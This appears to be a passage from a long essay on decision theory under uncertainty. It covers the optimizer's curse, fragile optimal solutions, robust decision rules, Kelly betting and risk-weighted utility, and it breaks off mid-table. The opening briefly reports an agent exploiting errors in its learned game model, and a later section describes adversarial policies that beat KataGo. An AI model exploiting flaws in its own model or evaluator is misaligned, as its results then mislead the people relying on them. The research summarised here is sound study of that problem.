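Some agents practice in a learned model of their environment, and they can also exploit errors in that model. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to survive in a video game where monsters throw fireballs. In the learned version of the game, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, but these did not work in the real game. Survival was the right objective, and the only error was in how the learned model predicted the monsters' behavior.

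### What to do without the right prior

A skeptic can correctly reply that none of these agents was maximizing expected utility. Timetable A had an estimate of 4, but its expected utility was 0.4, and a maximizer with the right prior would have chosen B. The agents' mistake was in their beliefs, so the optimizer's curse is not an argument against maximizing expected utility with the right probabilities.

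But her reply assumes that somebody has the right prior. B came out ahead when the true values had a variance of 1. With a variance of 9, A comes out ahead, because its corrected value is 2 and B's is about 1.46. The choice switches at a variance of 5, so a council that does not know how much timetables usually differ in value cannot tell which one to take. Ben-Haim asks where the prior is supposed to come from, and would rather look for options that stay acceptable even if the estimates are badly wrong.

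Sometimes the estimates themselves can supply the prior. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors. So if a hundred estimates have a variance of 10 and their errors have a variance of 9, the true values have a variance of about 1. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this general approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and the blogger used it in a paper published a year later.

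*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives a formula for the optimistic bias and subtracts the bias without using a prior. The agent in the paper knows exactly how good or bad each result would be and has to learn only how likely the results are. The formula assumes that the data come from the same conditions in which the decision will apply.

Methods like these can reduce the curse, but they don't guarantee good choices. In the 2006 portfolio study, a rule that shrank the estimated returns toward a common value did not shrink them enough, and it still had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal shares in all but one of the reported datasets.

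When an agent searches many options, even a rare mistake in its beliefs can determine which one it picks. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 timetables, whose true values again have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It believes that every estimate has a standard error of 0.5, but ten of them have a standard error of 10. It applies the Bayesian correction and picks the timetable with the highest result, which is nearly always one of the ten. On average, the agent expects a value of about 12 and gets about 0.2, while the best-looking of the other timetables would have been worth about 3.4.

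If the agent had considered only ten timetables at random, it would probably have missed the faulty estimates and ended up with about 1.4. So it does better by searching less, even though its objective is perfect. It could not discover this from its own beliefs, because it believes the wider search is worth far more.

The council can allow for the problem without knowing which estimates are wrong. It could limit how many timetables the agent considers, or have it test the winning timetable on a few routes before adopting it everywhere. The skeptic may say, perhaps correctly, that the council is then maximizing expected utility with better beliefs than the agent has. Even so, given those beliefs, the council should choose an agent that does not simply search as widely as it can and act on the highest score.

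## Fragile optimal solutions and decision rules for uncertain models

The optimizer's curse arises when an agent picks the highest of many noisy estimates. An agent can also go wrong with a single model of the world, by finding the best plan according to the model and carrying it out in a world that differs slightly. The plan usually does a little worse than expected, but sometimes it fails completely, even though the objective is exact and the calculation contains no mistakes.

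### An optimal controller with no margin for error

Control engineers design the systems that keep aircraft level and chemical reactors at the right temperature. Their objective is often a quadratic cost, which adds the squared deviations from the target to the squared effort used to correct them. If the system is linear (pushing twice as hard has twice the effect) and the disturbances and sensor errors follow bell curves, engineers can calculate exactly which controller has the lowest expected cost. They call it the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator.

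By 1977 engineers knew that an optimal controller has a large safety margin if it can observe the system's full state directly. For example, the motor can lose almost half its force before the system becomes unstable. They did not know what margin remained when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose full abstract is "There are none," showed that the controller has no guaranteed margin in that case.

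His proof is an example with two variables, which run away from their targets if nobody controls them. Let m be the motor's true strength divided by its strength in the model. The system becomes unstable if

m > 1 + 1/(df)

where d rises with the size of the disturbances and f with the weight that the cost gives to deviations. If d and f are both 4.24, the motor can be about 5.6 percent stronger than expected. If they are both 102, an error of 0.01 percent is enough to make the system unstable. Since d and f can be as large as you like, no margin is small enough to be safe in every case.

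This controller accounts for chance by minimizing the average cost over all the disturbances and sensor errors in the model. But the model contains only one value for the motor's strength, so a design doesn't score better for tolerating other values. Doyle advised engineers to check the margins of each design separately. He also suggested that they might gain some margin by assuming more noise than there is when estimating the state, which makes the estimate less accurate.

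### Linear programs whose best solutions fail

In a linear program, the objective and all the limits are linear, as in the example of the council dividing its buses between the town and the villages. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) took 90 such programs from NETLIB, a standard collection of test problems, and checked how small errors in the data would affect their optimal solutions.

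Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, describe one of these programs, PILOT4. It has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, one of which requires a certain sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal solution, one term adds about 104,958 to the sum and the others subtract about 104,935, leaving exactly 23.4. The subtracted terms depend on coefficients such as 8.598819, which probably describe some machine or forecast and are unlikely to be accurate to seven digits. If each subtracted term is really 0.1 percent larger, the sum falls short of the required 23.4 by about 105, or about 450 percent of the requirement.

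Errors will rarely all point in the worst direction, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also tried random errors of up to 0.1 percent. The solution still violated the constraint half the time, and in 18 percent of all trials it did so by more than 150 percent. The solution leaves no slack, so any net error in the wrong direction breaks the constraint.

In 13 of the 90 programs, errors of 0.01 percent in the coefficients could make the optimal solution violate constraints by more than 50 percent. In PILOT4 the worst violation was 210,000 percent. The remedy was to look for the best solution that satisfies the constraints for every set of coefficients within the assumed error. Allowing for errors of up to 0.1 percent made the objective less than 1 percent worse in every program. So each program had a solution that was nearly optimal and not fragile, but ordinary optimization does not take fragility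 into account.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, found the same problem in engineering designs. One was an antenna made of 40 rings, where the designer chooses how much to amplify each ring's signal. Its sensitivity should be close to 1 in the directions of interest and as low as possible elsewhere. With exact amplification, the optimal design had an unwanted sensitivity of 0.018. When the amplifiers were off by up to 0.1 percent, the unwanted sensitivity was between 97 and 536 in 100 simulated antennas. A robust design had an unwanted sensitivity of 0.065 with exact amplification, and never more than 0.0712 with errors of 2 percent.

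Another bracket, made of thin bars, was designed to bend as little as possible under a given load. The optimal design bent so easily in other directions that a load only 1 percent as large could do 17 times as much work in bending it. A robust version was only 0.24 percent worse under the intended load.

A maximizer that accounted for all the values the coefficients might take, and for the consequences of violating a constraint, would have rejected these fragile solutions. The study is therefore evidence against treating estimates as exact, as people commonly do when they use optimization software.

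### A forest arranged for the expected fires

The fragility in Doyle's controller and the linear programs was an unintended by-product of the calculation. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that designing a system to withstand particular dangers can itself make it fragile to others. They simulated a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square holds a tree or is bare. A spark lands on one square and, if it hits a tree, burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterward.

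A program planted trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most, and the yield rose above 0.9. The bare squares formed firebreaks that divided the trees into patches, which were smaller where sparks were more common.

A single row of 100 plots shows why such a forest is fragile. Suppose the forester can leave one plot bare and believes that 90 percent of sparks land in the first ten plots. The best choice is to leave the tenth bare, so that most fires burn only nine trees.

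| Bare plot | Trees left if sparks land where expected | Trees left if sparks land evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 83 | 17 |
| Fiftieth | 50 | 50 |

Leaving the fiftieth plot bare is much worse if the forester is right about the sparks and much better if they land evenly. Construction flaws also matter, since one stray tree in the firebreak lets the fire through. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often handle this by accepting less than the highest yield. They see the same combination of strength and fragility in power grids and computer networks, which withstand most common faults but occasionally collapse after a small, unexpected one. They do not offer the model as a guide to real forests.

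### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go has an exact objective, which is to win. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human in ordinary play, learned by playing against itself. It estimates its chance of winning from each position and searches ahead for good moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used for KataGo, the attacker won more than 97 percent of games against it at superhuman settings. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger that KataGo misjudged. Searching further helped KataGo only somewhat, and it still lost 72 percent of games when it examined 10 million positions per move.

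Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several Go programs. Even a novice can easily defend against it once someone explains it, so one might expect a superhuman program to learn the defense easily. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new attackers against each.

| Defense | New attacker's win rate | Search steps per move by the defender |
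|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made positions that show the trick | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The practice positions worked perfectly against the original attacker, but the new one used a larger, more oblong ring. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The program trained for nine rounds lost 81 percent of games to a separate new attacker when it searched 512 steps per move, but 4 percent when it searched 4,096.

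Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think training on enough attacks might eventually produce a secure program. They suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because an opponent with the same blind spots never exploits them.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one, but the match did not test the defenses. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, describes careful, conventional play. Shin started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and tried to protect that lead. He had five hours for the game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to the Korean newspaper report *AI 넘은 申의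 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026).

KataGo's estimates are excellent in the positions that strong players normally reach and badly wrong in some that they avoid. An attacker looks for the positions where the estimates are wrong, whereas weather disrupts a bus timetable without targeting its weak points. The Go results therefore show how serious a hidden error can be, but not how often an agent would run into one without an opponent.

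### Three rules for choosing under several models

A robust decision rule selects an option with acceptable results under many possible models of the world, rather than the option with the best result under one. Suppose the council has two models of how people will travel next year. In the commuter model, most people go to the town center every morning. In the scattered model, they travel in all directions throughout the day. The council is 90 percent confident in the commuter model.

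Let U(a, m) be the utility of plan a if model m is correct, and let p(m) be the probability that m is correct. A maximizer would average each plan's utilities across the models, weighted by these probabilities.

The simplest maxmin rule ignores the probabilities and chooses the plan with the best worst result, min U(a, m) over the models. Minimax regret is a different rule, based on how much better you could have done if you had known the correct model:

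regret(a, m) = (highest U(b, m) of any plan b) − U(a, m)

The council would find the largest regret that each plan could cause, and choose the plan for which it is smallest.

| Plan | Commuter model | Scattered model | Expected utility | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 62 |
| Hedged | 70 | 60 | 69 | 60 | 30 |
| Cautious | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 38 |

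Expected utility favors the specialized plan, minimax regret favors the hedged plan, and maxmin favors the cautious plan. The specialized plan has zero regret if the commuter model is right but a regret of 62 if the scattered model is right, because it is then worth nothing while the cautious plan is worth 62.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more flexible rule, maxmin expected utility, for someone who has a set C of possible probabilities instead of a single one. The value of a plan is its lowest expected utility across the set:

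MEU(a) = min over p in C of [p(1)U(a, 1) + p(2)U(a, 2)]

If the council can say only that the commuter model has a probability between 60 and 95 percent, the values are 60 for the specialized plan, 66 for the hedged plan and 62 for the cautious plan. The council therefore chooses the hedged plan. It chooses the specialized plan if the range is 80 to 95 percent, and the cautious plan if the range is 10 to 95 percent. If the set contains only one probability, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility.

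The rule can explain a common pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because the chances of red and black in the unknown urn add up to 1, so they cannot both be less than one half. Suppose instead that someone thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 40 to 60 percent. A $100 bet on either color could then be worth as little as $40 on average, compared with $50 for the known urn.

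Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for expected utility. They weakened the independence axiom to require only that the ranking of two options stay the same when both are mixed with something whose value is certain. They also assumed that the agent never objects to hedging between two equally good options. An agent that meets these and some more standard conditions chooses as if it had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them.

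### Making a good enough result as safe as possible

Ben-Haim, who doubted that people could find the right prior for correcting estimates, developed info-gap theory for cases where they know neither the probabilities nor how wrong their model could be. An analyst starts with a best estimate ũ of some unknown quantity u and a requirement r that the result must meet. The robustness of a plan is how wrong the estimate can be before the plan might miss the requirement:

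robustness(a, r) = the largest α such that U(a, u) ≥ r for every u within α of ũ

The analyst chooses the plan with the greatest robustness. In the council's case, u could be the probability that the commuter model is correct, and ũ the council's estimate of 0.9. The hedged plan has an expected utility of 60 + 10u, so it meets a requirement of 65 as long as u is at least 0.5. Its robustness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

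| Required expected utility | Specialized | Hedged | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 65 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Never meets it |
| 80 | 0.10 | Never meets it | Never meets it |

A council that needs 61 should choose the cautious plan, one that needs 65 should choose the hedged plan, and one that needs 80 should choose the specialized plan. The more a council needs, the smaller the error that could make its plan fail.

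In 2011 the psychologist Barry Schwartz, with Ben-Haim and the physician Cliff Dacso, argued that people facing this kind of uncertainty should choose this way, a norm they called robust satisficing. In their view, people often have no meaningful probabilities, so someone who claims to be maximizing expected utility may be deceiving herself. She should decide what result would be good enough and choose the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. Unlike ordinary satisficing, this requires comparing how safely the options reach the threshold.

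The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad assessed this norm in 2022. They focused on long-term planning methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts using these methods simulate each policy in a large number of possible futures and look for policies that do acceptably well in many of them.

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the norm is attractive only because it tacitly reintroduces probabilities. Doing well in many futures sounds good because we assume that one of those futures is likely to happen. If analysts count futures, the result can also depend on how they divide them. Suppose one timetable works only if the town's factory stays open and another works only if it closes. Each succeeds in one future out of two. If the analysts divide the closure into three futures by month, the second timetable succeeds in three futures out of four,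 although nobody has learned anything about the factory.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should care only about reaching a threshold. If one policy scores 90 in every future and another scores 66, both pass a threshold of 65, but the first is plainly better. An agent could give weight to robustness and still prefer higher scores. They look for a justification in decision theory and voting theory, and use what they find to choose between versions of the norm. The comparison with voting treats each model as a voter. In approval voting, for example, people mark every candidate they find acceptable, and nobody has to compare the strength of different voters' preferences.

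The threshold makes most sense when crossing it has important consequences. If a water company must supply a city through a drought, running out is a disaster and having extra water is worth little. The council's timetable has no such threshold, so the council would have to explain why it requires 65 and not 67, since requiring 67 would change its choice from the hedged plan to the specialized one.

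### Deciding which models to include

A robust rule protects only against the models its user includes. Two foresters can both apply maxmin and choose different firebreaks if one plans for sparks in the first ten plots and the other for sparks everywhere.

Expected utility has the same problem, since it also needs a list of possibilities, along with their probabilities. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that the probabilities are often harder to specify. The true coefficients of PILOT4, for example, are fixed but not known exactly. An engineer may be able to say that each is within 0.1 percent of its estimate but have no basis for saying how likely the values in that range are.

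A safety margin is also easy to add to a set of models. Ben-Tal and colleagues compare this with building a railroad bridge, where engineers make the bars 30 to 50 percent thicker than the calculations require. The designer of a robust antenna can allow for larger errors than she expects. If she used probabilities instead, she could make one danger count for more only by making something else count for less, because probabilities have to add up to 1.

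Extra margin can also help with errors outside the set. The robust antenna design allowed for errors of 0.1 percent and still worked with errors of 2 percent, though these were larger errors of the same kind. KataGo's practice positions protected it from the original trick but not from a slightly different ring.

### When caution costs too much

Maxmin chooses the cautious plan even if the council is 99.99 percent sure of the commuter model. Compared with the hedged plan, the cautious plan scores 8 points lower in the future that will almost certainly happen and 2 points higher in one that almost certainly will not. Few people would accept this, and the simple version of maxmin is hard to defend when the council has good evidence about which model is right.

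The objection is weaker against Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Good evidence narrows the set of probabilities, and with a range of 99 to 100 percent the rule selects the specialized plan. Information about the errors can similarly reduce the performance lost to caution. If the antenna designer guards against all 40 amplifiers having their most harmful errors at once, her best design has an unwanted sensitivity of 0.110. If she has good reason to think the errors are random and independent, she can ignore such unlikely combinations and lower the sensitivity to 0.065.

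*The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) uses people's judgment to rule out models. Suppose a company is considering two new product ranges for a store. Range A earns between $20 and $40 per customer, depending on what share of the customers are young, and range B earns $60 minus what A earns. Each new range earns only $20 in its own worst case. The manager's current range earns $26, so a cautious company would keep it.

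But the manager knows her customers, and the company doubts that any range could earn more than $32. If that is right, neither A nor B can earn more than $32, so A must earn at least $28. Switching to A is then better than keeping the present range even in the worst case. If the company is wrong about the $32, A might still earn only $20. Sturt would show the company what each choice guarantees under different beliefs and let it decide how far to trust the manager.

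Caution also worsens the objective value much more in some problems than in others. In the linear programs, protecting against errors of 0.1 percent worsened it by less than 1 percent. The council would lose 21 of its expected 90 points by moving from the specialized plan to the hedged one, so it needs a much stronger reason to doubt its model.

### Sniedovich's criticism of info-gap theory

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has long criticized info-gap theory. Its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the best estimate may be little more than a guess. But the method starts at the estimate and works outward until the plan first fails, so nothing beyond that point affects the result.

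Suppose the council guesses that 10,000 people will ride the buses each day. Timetable A works only if the number is from 8,000 to 12,000. Timetable B works for every number except those between 8,400 and 8,500. A has a robustness of 2,000 riders and B has 1,500, so info-gap theory recommends A, but B is clearly the better choice if 10,000 is only a guess.

Sniedovich also argues that the method is not new, because it is a maxmin rule that takes the worst case within the area around the estimate. Ben-Haim replies that an ordinary maxmin analysis requires people to say how bad things could get, which they often do not know, while info-gap theory only calculates how much error a plan can withstand. An analyst may find this measure of error useful even if the mathematics is the same.

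The criticism about the estimate is more serious, though it applies less to I-beams than to bus ridership. When an engineer knows that her measurements are roughly right, the truth is probably close to her estimate, and it is well worth knowing how large an error a design can withstand. When the estimate is a guess, the council should look at the whole range of possibilities, as the RAND analysts do.

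### Whether the rules only maximize something else

Maxmin maximizes the worst result, and info-gap theory maximizes robustness. A skeptic may conclude that supporters of these rules are still optimizing and have just changed the objective.

In some cases this is right. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, made Carlson and Doyle's model forest safer by maximizing a utility function that gives extra weight to large losses. Average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, while huge fires became much rarer. They also expected the new design to cope better with gaps in the firebreaks, because its largest patches were smaller. They used known probabilities and ordinary expected utility throughout.

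Other rules, such as minimax regret, do not fit this description. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth timetable to the council, worth 0 under the commuter model and 100 under the scattered model. The hedged plan's largest regret rises from 30 to 40, while the cautious plan's stays at 38. Minimax regret now selects the cautious plan instead of the hedged one, although neither has changed and the council does not want the new timetable. No fixed ranking of the plans can produce both choices, for the same reason that none could reproduce the rule permitting any outcome with 80 percent of the best available wellbeing. Many people regard this as a defect of minimax regret, but it also means that the rule is not equivalent to maximizing a fixed objective.

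Maxmin expected utility gives each plan a fixed score, but as the bets on the urns show, there may be no single probability distribution under which every plan's score equals its expected utility. If the skeptic counts this as optimizing, she has given up the claim that a correct objective and correct beliefs are enough to tell the agent what to do, because the agent also needs a rule for choosing a plan given a set of probability distributions.

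Her better reply is that the council should include its doubts about the model in its probabilities. If models in which it was 90 percent confident have proved right only 60 percent of the time, it should use 60 percent. The specialized plan is then worth 60 and the hedged plan 66, so the council would choose the hedged plan by maximizing expected utility, without any special rule. It doesn't need an exact figure. It only needs to judge whether the probability is above two thirds, in which case the specialized plan is best.

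This works if the council has a record of past forecasts, or can at least tell whether the probability is above or below two thirds. If its evidence is compatible with both 50 and 90 percent, the skeptic can tell it to pick a number in between, but the number it picks will determine which timetable it adopts.

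## Variance, ruin and small chances of enormous value

Robust decision rules are for people who do not know the probabilities. Someone who knows them can calculate the expected utility of every option and, according to the skeptic's fourth premise, should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Gambling is a good test of that premise because a gambler may know the odds exactly and can make the same bet many times.

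### Betting everything on a favorable coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and you can bet as much of your money as you like on heads at even odds. If you bet everything on each toss, your average wealth is multiplied by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 each time, so after 20 tosses the average is about 38 times what you started with. But you lose everything unless you win all 20 tosses, and the chance of that is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The whole average comes from that one case, in which you end up with about a million times your original money.

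Now suppose you bet a fraction f of your money each time. A win multiplies your money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many tosses you will win about 60 percent of the time, so with each toss the logarithm of your wealth grows on average by

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is largest where its slope is zero:

0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f)

The solution is f = 0.2, so your money grows fastest if you bet 20 percent of it each time. Kelly (1956) derived the general rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, and gamblers and investors now call it the Kelly criterion.

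| Share of wealth bet each time | Average wealth after 20 tosses | Median wealth after 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 4.7 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 38 | 0 |

Suppose every gambler starts with 1 and every bet is in her favor. Gamblers who bet 40 percent of their money each time end with more on average than those who bet 20 percent, but the median gambler betting 40 percent loses money.

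In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with a 60 percent chance of heads. The maximum payout was $250. A player who steadily bet between 10 and 20 percent of their money on each toss would have had about a 95 percent chance of reaching the maximum. Only 21 percent of the players reached it, while 28 percent went bust. Eighteen players bet everything on a single toss.

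### Samuelson's objection to the Kelly criterion

Kelly proved that someone who follows his rule will, with probability 1, eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who always bets a different fraction. But in a game that ends after a fixed number of tosses, he wrote, the best bet depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. His rule also assumes that people reinvest their winnings. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins, he should maximize his average winnings.

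The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that everyone should bet this way. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011; first published in 1971) points out that a strategy can be virtually certain to leave you richer than another and still have a lower expected utility. With the 60 percent coin, a gambler whose utility is her wealth w should bet all of it. She should bet about 38 percent if her utility is √w, 20 percent if it is ln w, and about 10 percent if it is −1/w. These fractions are the same whether she tosses the coin once or a million times.

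Samuelson (2011) restates the case in words of one syllable in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*. He grants that the Kelly bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but the rare exceptions may matter a great deal. The gambler who bets everything cares about the one case in 27,000 in which she makes a fortune, and a very cautious gambler cares about the rare runs in which the Kelly bettor loses heavily.

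In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) recommends Kelly betting for many purposes but agrees that it can lead to heavy losses. He describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, with each bet returning an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. The median Kelly bettor turned $1,000 into about $17,000, and 166 ended with more than $100,000, but the unluckiest ended with $18. Among bettors who staked half as much, the median was about $8,000 and the worst result was $145.

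### Peters's argument from time

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters argues that economists have been averaging over the wrong thing. He considers a fair coin that adds 50 percent to your wealth on heads and takes away 40 percent on tails. You gain 5 percent per toss on average, but one head and one tail together leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of your money. After 100 tosses, a starting sum of $1,000 has an average value of about $131,500 and a median value of about $5.

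A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, because nearly everyone who keeps playing loses almost everything while average wealth rises. Peters objects that an expected value averages over many copies of you in parallel universes, whose winnings you can't share. He would instead maximize the growth rate of wealth over time. This amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth when people win and lose percentages of their wealth, and average wealth when they win and lose fixed sums.

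Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility is a way of ranking gambles, including those a person faces only once, and needs neither parallel universes nor any assumption about time. They also show that the growth rate can be a terrible guide. Suppose you have $10,000 and a choice between two investments that each last three rounds. The first divides your money by 1,000 every round, so you certainly end with less than a cent. The second multiplies it by 10 every round, except that each round has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power 200,000 instead. The second gives you a better than 99.9 percent chance of $10 million, but the first has the higher average growth rate because the second's rare disaster is so extreme.

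Peters also relies on an experiment in Copenhagen that gave the same people both kinds of gamble. According to *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, their choices fitted a roughly linear utility function when betting fixed sums and a roughly logarithmic one when betting percentages. Doctor and colleagues object that the experimenters analyzed every choice as though it paid out immediately, although only ten randomly selected rounds out of 312 counted toward each final payment. Percentages are also harder to reason about, which may have made people more cautious. Even if people adapt as Peters predicts, that would not show that they should.

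### Putting the caution into the utility function

The skeptic can agree with Kelly, Samuelson and Peters that most people should not bet everything, and argue that an objective that counts dollars is misspecified. An extra thousand dollars matters less to a millionaire than to someone who is broke, so the correct utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of wealth, betting everything on the 60 percent coin gives 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85 times the expected utility of not betting, so a maximizer declines.

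This is a good reply for money, but the designer has to choose the curve carefully. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent that maximizes expected log wealth would refuse a bet with a one in a trillion chance of losing everything, no matter how much it could win.

The reply is less convincing for goods that do not lose value as they accumulate. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees and cares only about pleasure. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has a higher average, 50, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the certain 49.

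### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak published a theory that allows for people like Sheila by keeping the value of outcomes separate from caution about risk. If a gamble has two possible outcomes, and p is the chance of the better one, its risk-weighted utility is

u(worse) + r(p)[u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r turns a probability into a weight. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse, and Sheila's gamble is worth

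0 + 0.5² × (100 − 0) = 25

so she takes the certain 49. With this r, an agent values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries, and both tries would give Sheila 100 birds only a quarter of the time. She does not have to be nearly so cautious to prefer the 49, since raising p to the power 1.03 is enough.

The formula also gives an agent another way to decline Cowen's game. The agent can count two Earths as exactly twice as good as one and believe the stated odds, yet value the game at 0.51² × 2 ≈ 0.52 Earths, less than the one it already has.

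A skeptic may doubt that Sheila needs a new theory, because ordinary expected utility gives the same answer if 49 birds are worth more than half as much to her as 100. Pettigrew rules this out by stipulating that every bird adds the same pleasure, but the skeptic can reply that utility represents Sheila's preferences and need not measure pleasure. A single choice cannot settle this, because some utility function will always fit it.

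### Allais's tickets and the order of events

Allais's hundred tickets are a better test, because no utility function for money fits both of the choices people usually make. With three possible results, Buchak's formula starts with the utility of the worst. It adds the gain in utility from the worst to the middle result, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least the middle result. It then adds the gain from the middle to the best result, multiplied by r(q), where q is the chance of getting the best. If utility is the number of dollars, a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last is worth r(0.99) × 2,400 + r(0.33) × 100.

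| Option | r(p) = p | r(p) = p^1.3 | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 for certain | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 | 2,409 | 2,393 | 2,363 |
| $2,400 on 34 tickets | 816 | 590 | 277 |
| $2,500 on 33 tickets | 825 | 592 | 272 |

A risk-neutral agent takes the chance of $2,500 in both choices, and an agent with r(p) = p² takes the $2,400 in both. An agent with the milder r(p) = p^1.3 takes the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second, as many people do. Both choices include one ticket that pays $2,400 under one option and nothing under the other. This ticket always has a 1 percent probability, but its weight is 1.30 percent in the first choice, where it is the only losing ticket, and 0.94 percent in the second, where most tickets lose under either option. Under the independence axiom, the other tickets could not affect its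 weight in this way.

Defenders of independence object that people who violate it can abandon their own plans when they make decisions in stages. Suppose that in the first choice, the organizers first announce whether the winning ticket is among the 66 that pay $2,400 whichever option you choose. If it is not, you choose between $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before the announcement, an agent with r(p) = p^1.3 plans to take the $2,400. Afterward, it values the gamble at 2,500 × (33/34)^1.3, or about 2,405, so it takes the gamble instead.

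An agent that foresees this would pay $5 beforehand to have the gamble removed. It would then get $2,395 for certain, though it could have had $2,400 by sticking to its plan. An expected utility maximizer would never pay to lose an option in this way.

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can adopt a plan and carry it out even if she would otherwise choose differently when the time comes. This saves the $5, but she has to take an option she now thinks is worse. Others see nothing irrational in paying to restrict your own later choices, as a smoker restricts his by giving his cigarettes to a friend.

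The answer can also depend on whether an agent evaluates its bets one at a time or together. An agent with r(p) = p² values a $1 bet on the 60 percent coin at −1 + 0.36 × 2 = −$0.28 and refuses it. But it values a hundred such bets together at about +$14.50, because losses and gains largely cancel out. In his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson criticized a colleague who refused one favorable bet but would have agreed to a hundred. He warned that winning would be virtually certain but not completely certain, and that the improbable loss would be very large.

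These objections give an owner some reason to revise her preferences. If she keeps Allais's pattern anyway, her agent needs both r and u.

### When caution favors extinction

A risk-averse rule can still be unsafe. Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities concern the long-term future. He imagines a philanthropist who can make human extinction in the next century slightly less likely, or can make it slightly more likely by funding a charity that works for a painless end to humanity. He counts one year of extremely happy human life as one unit of value.

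| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

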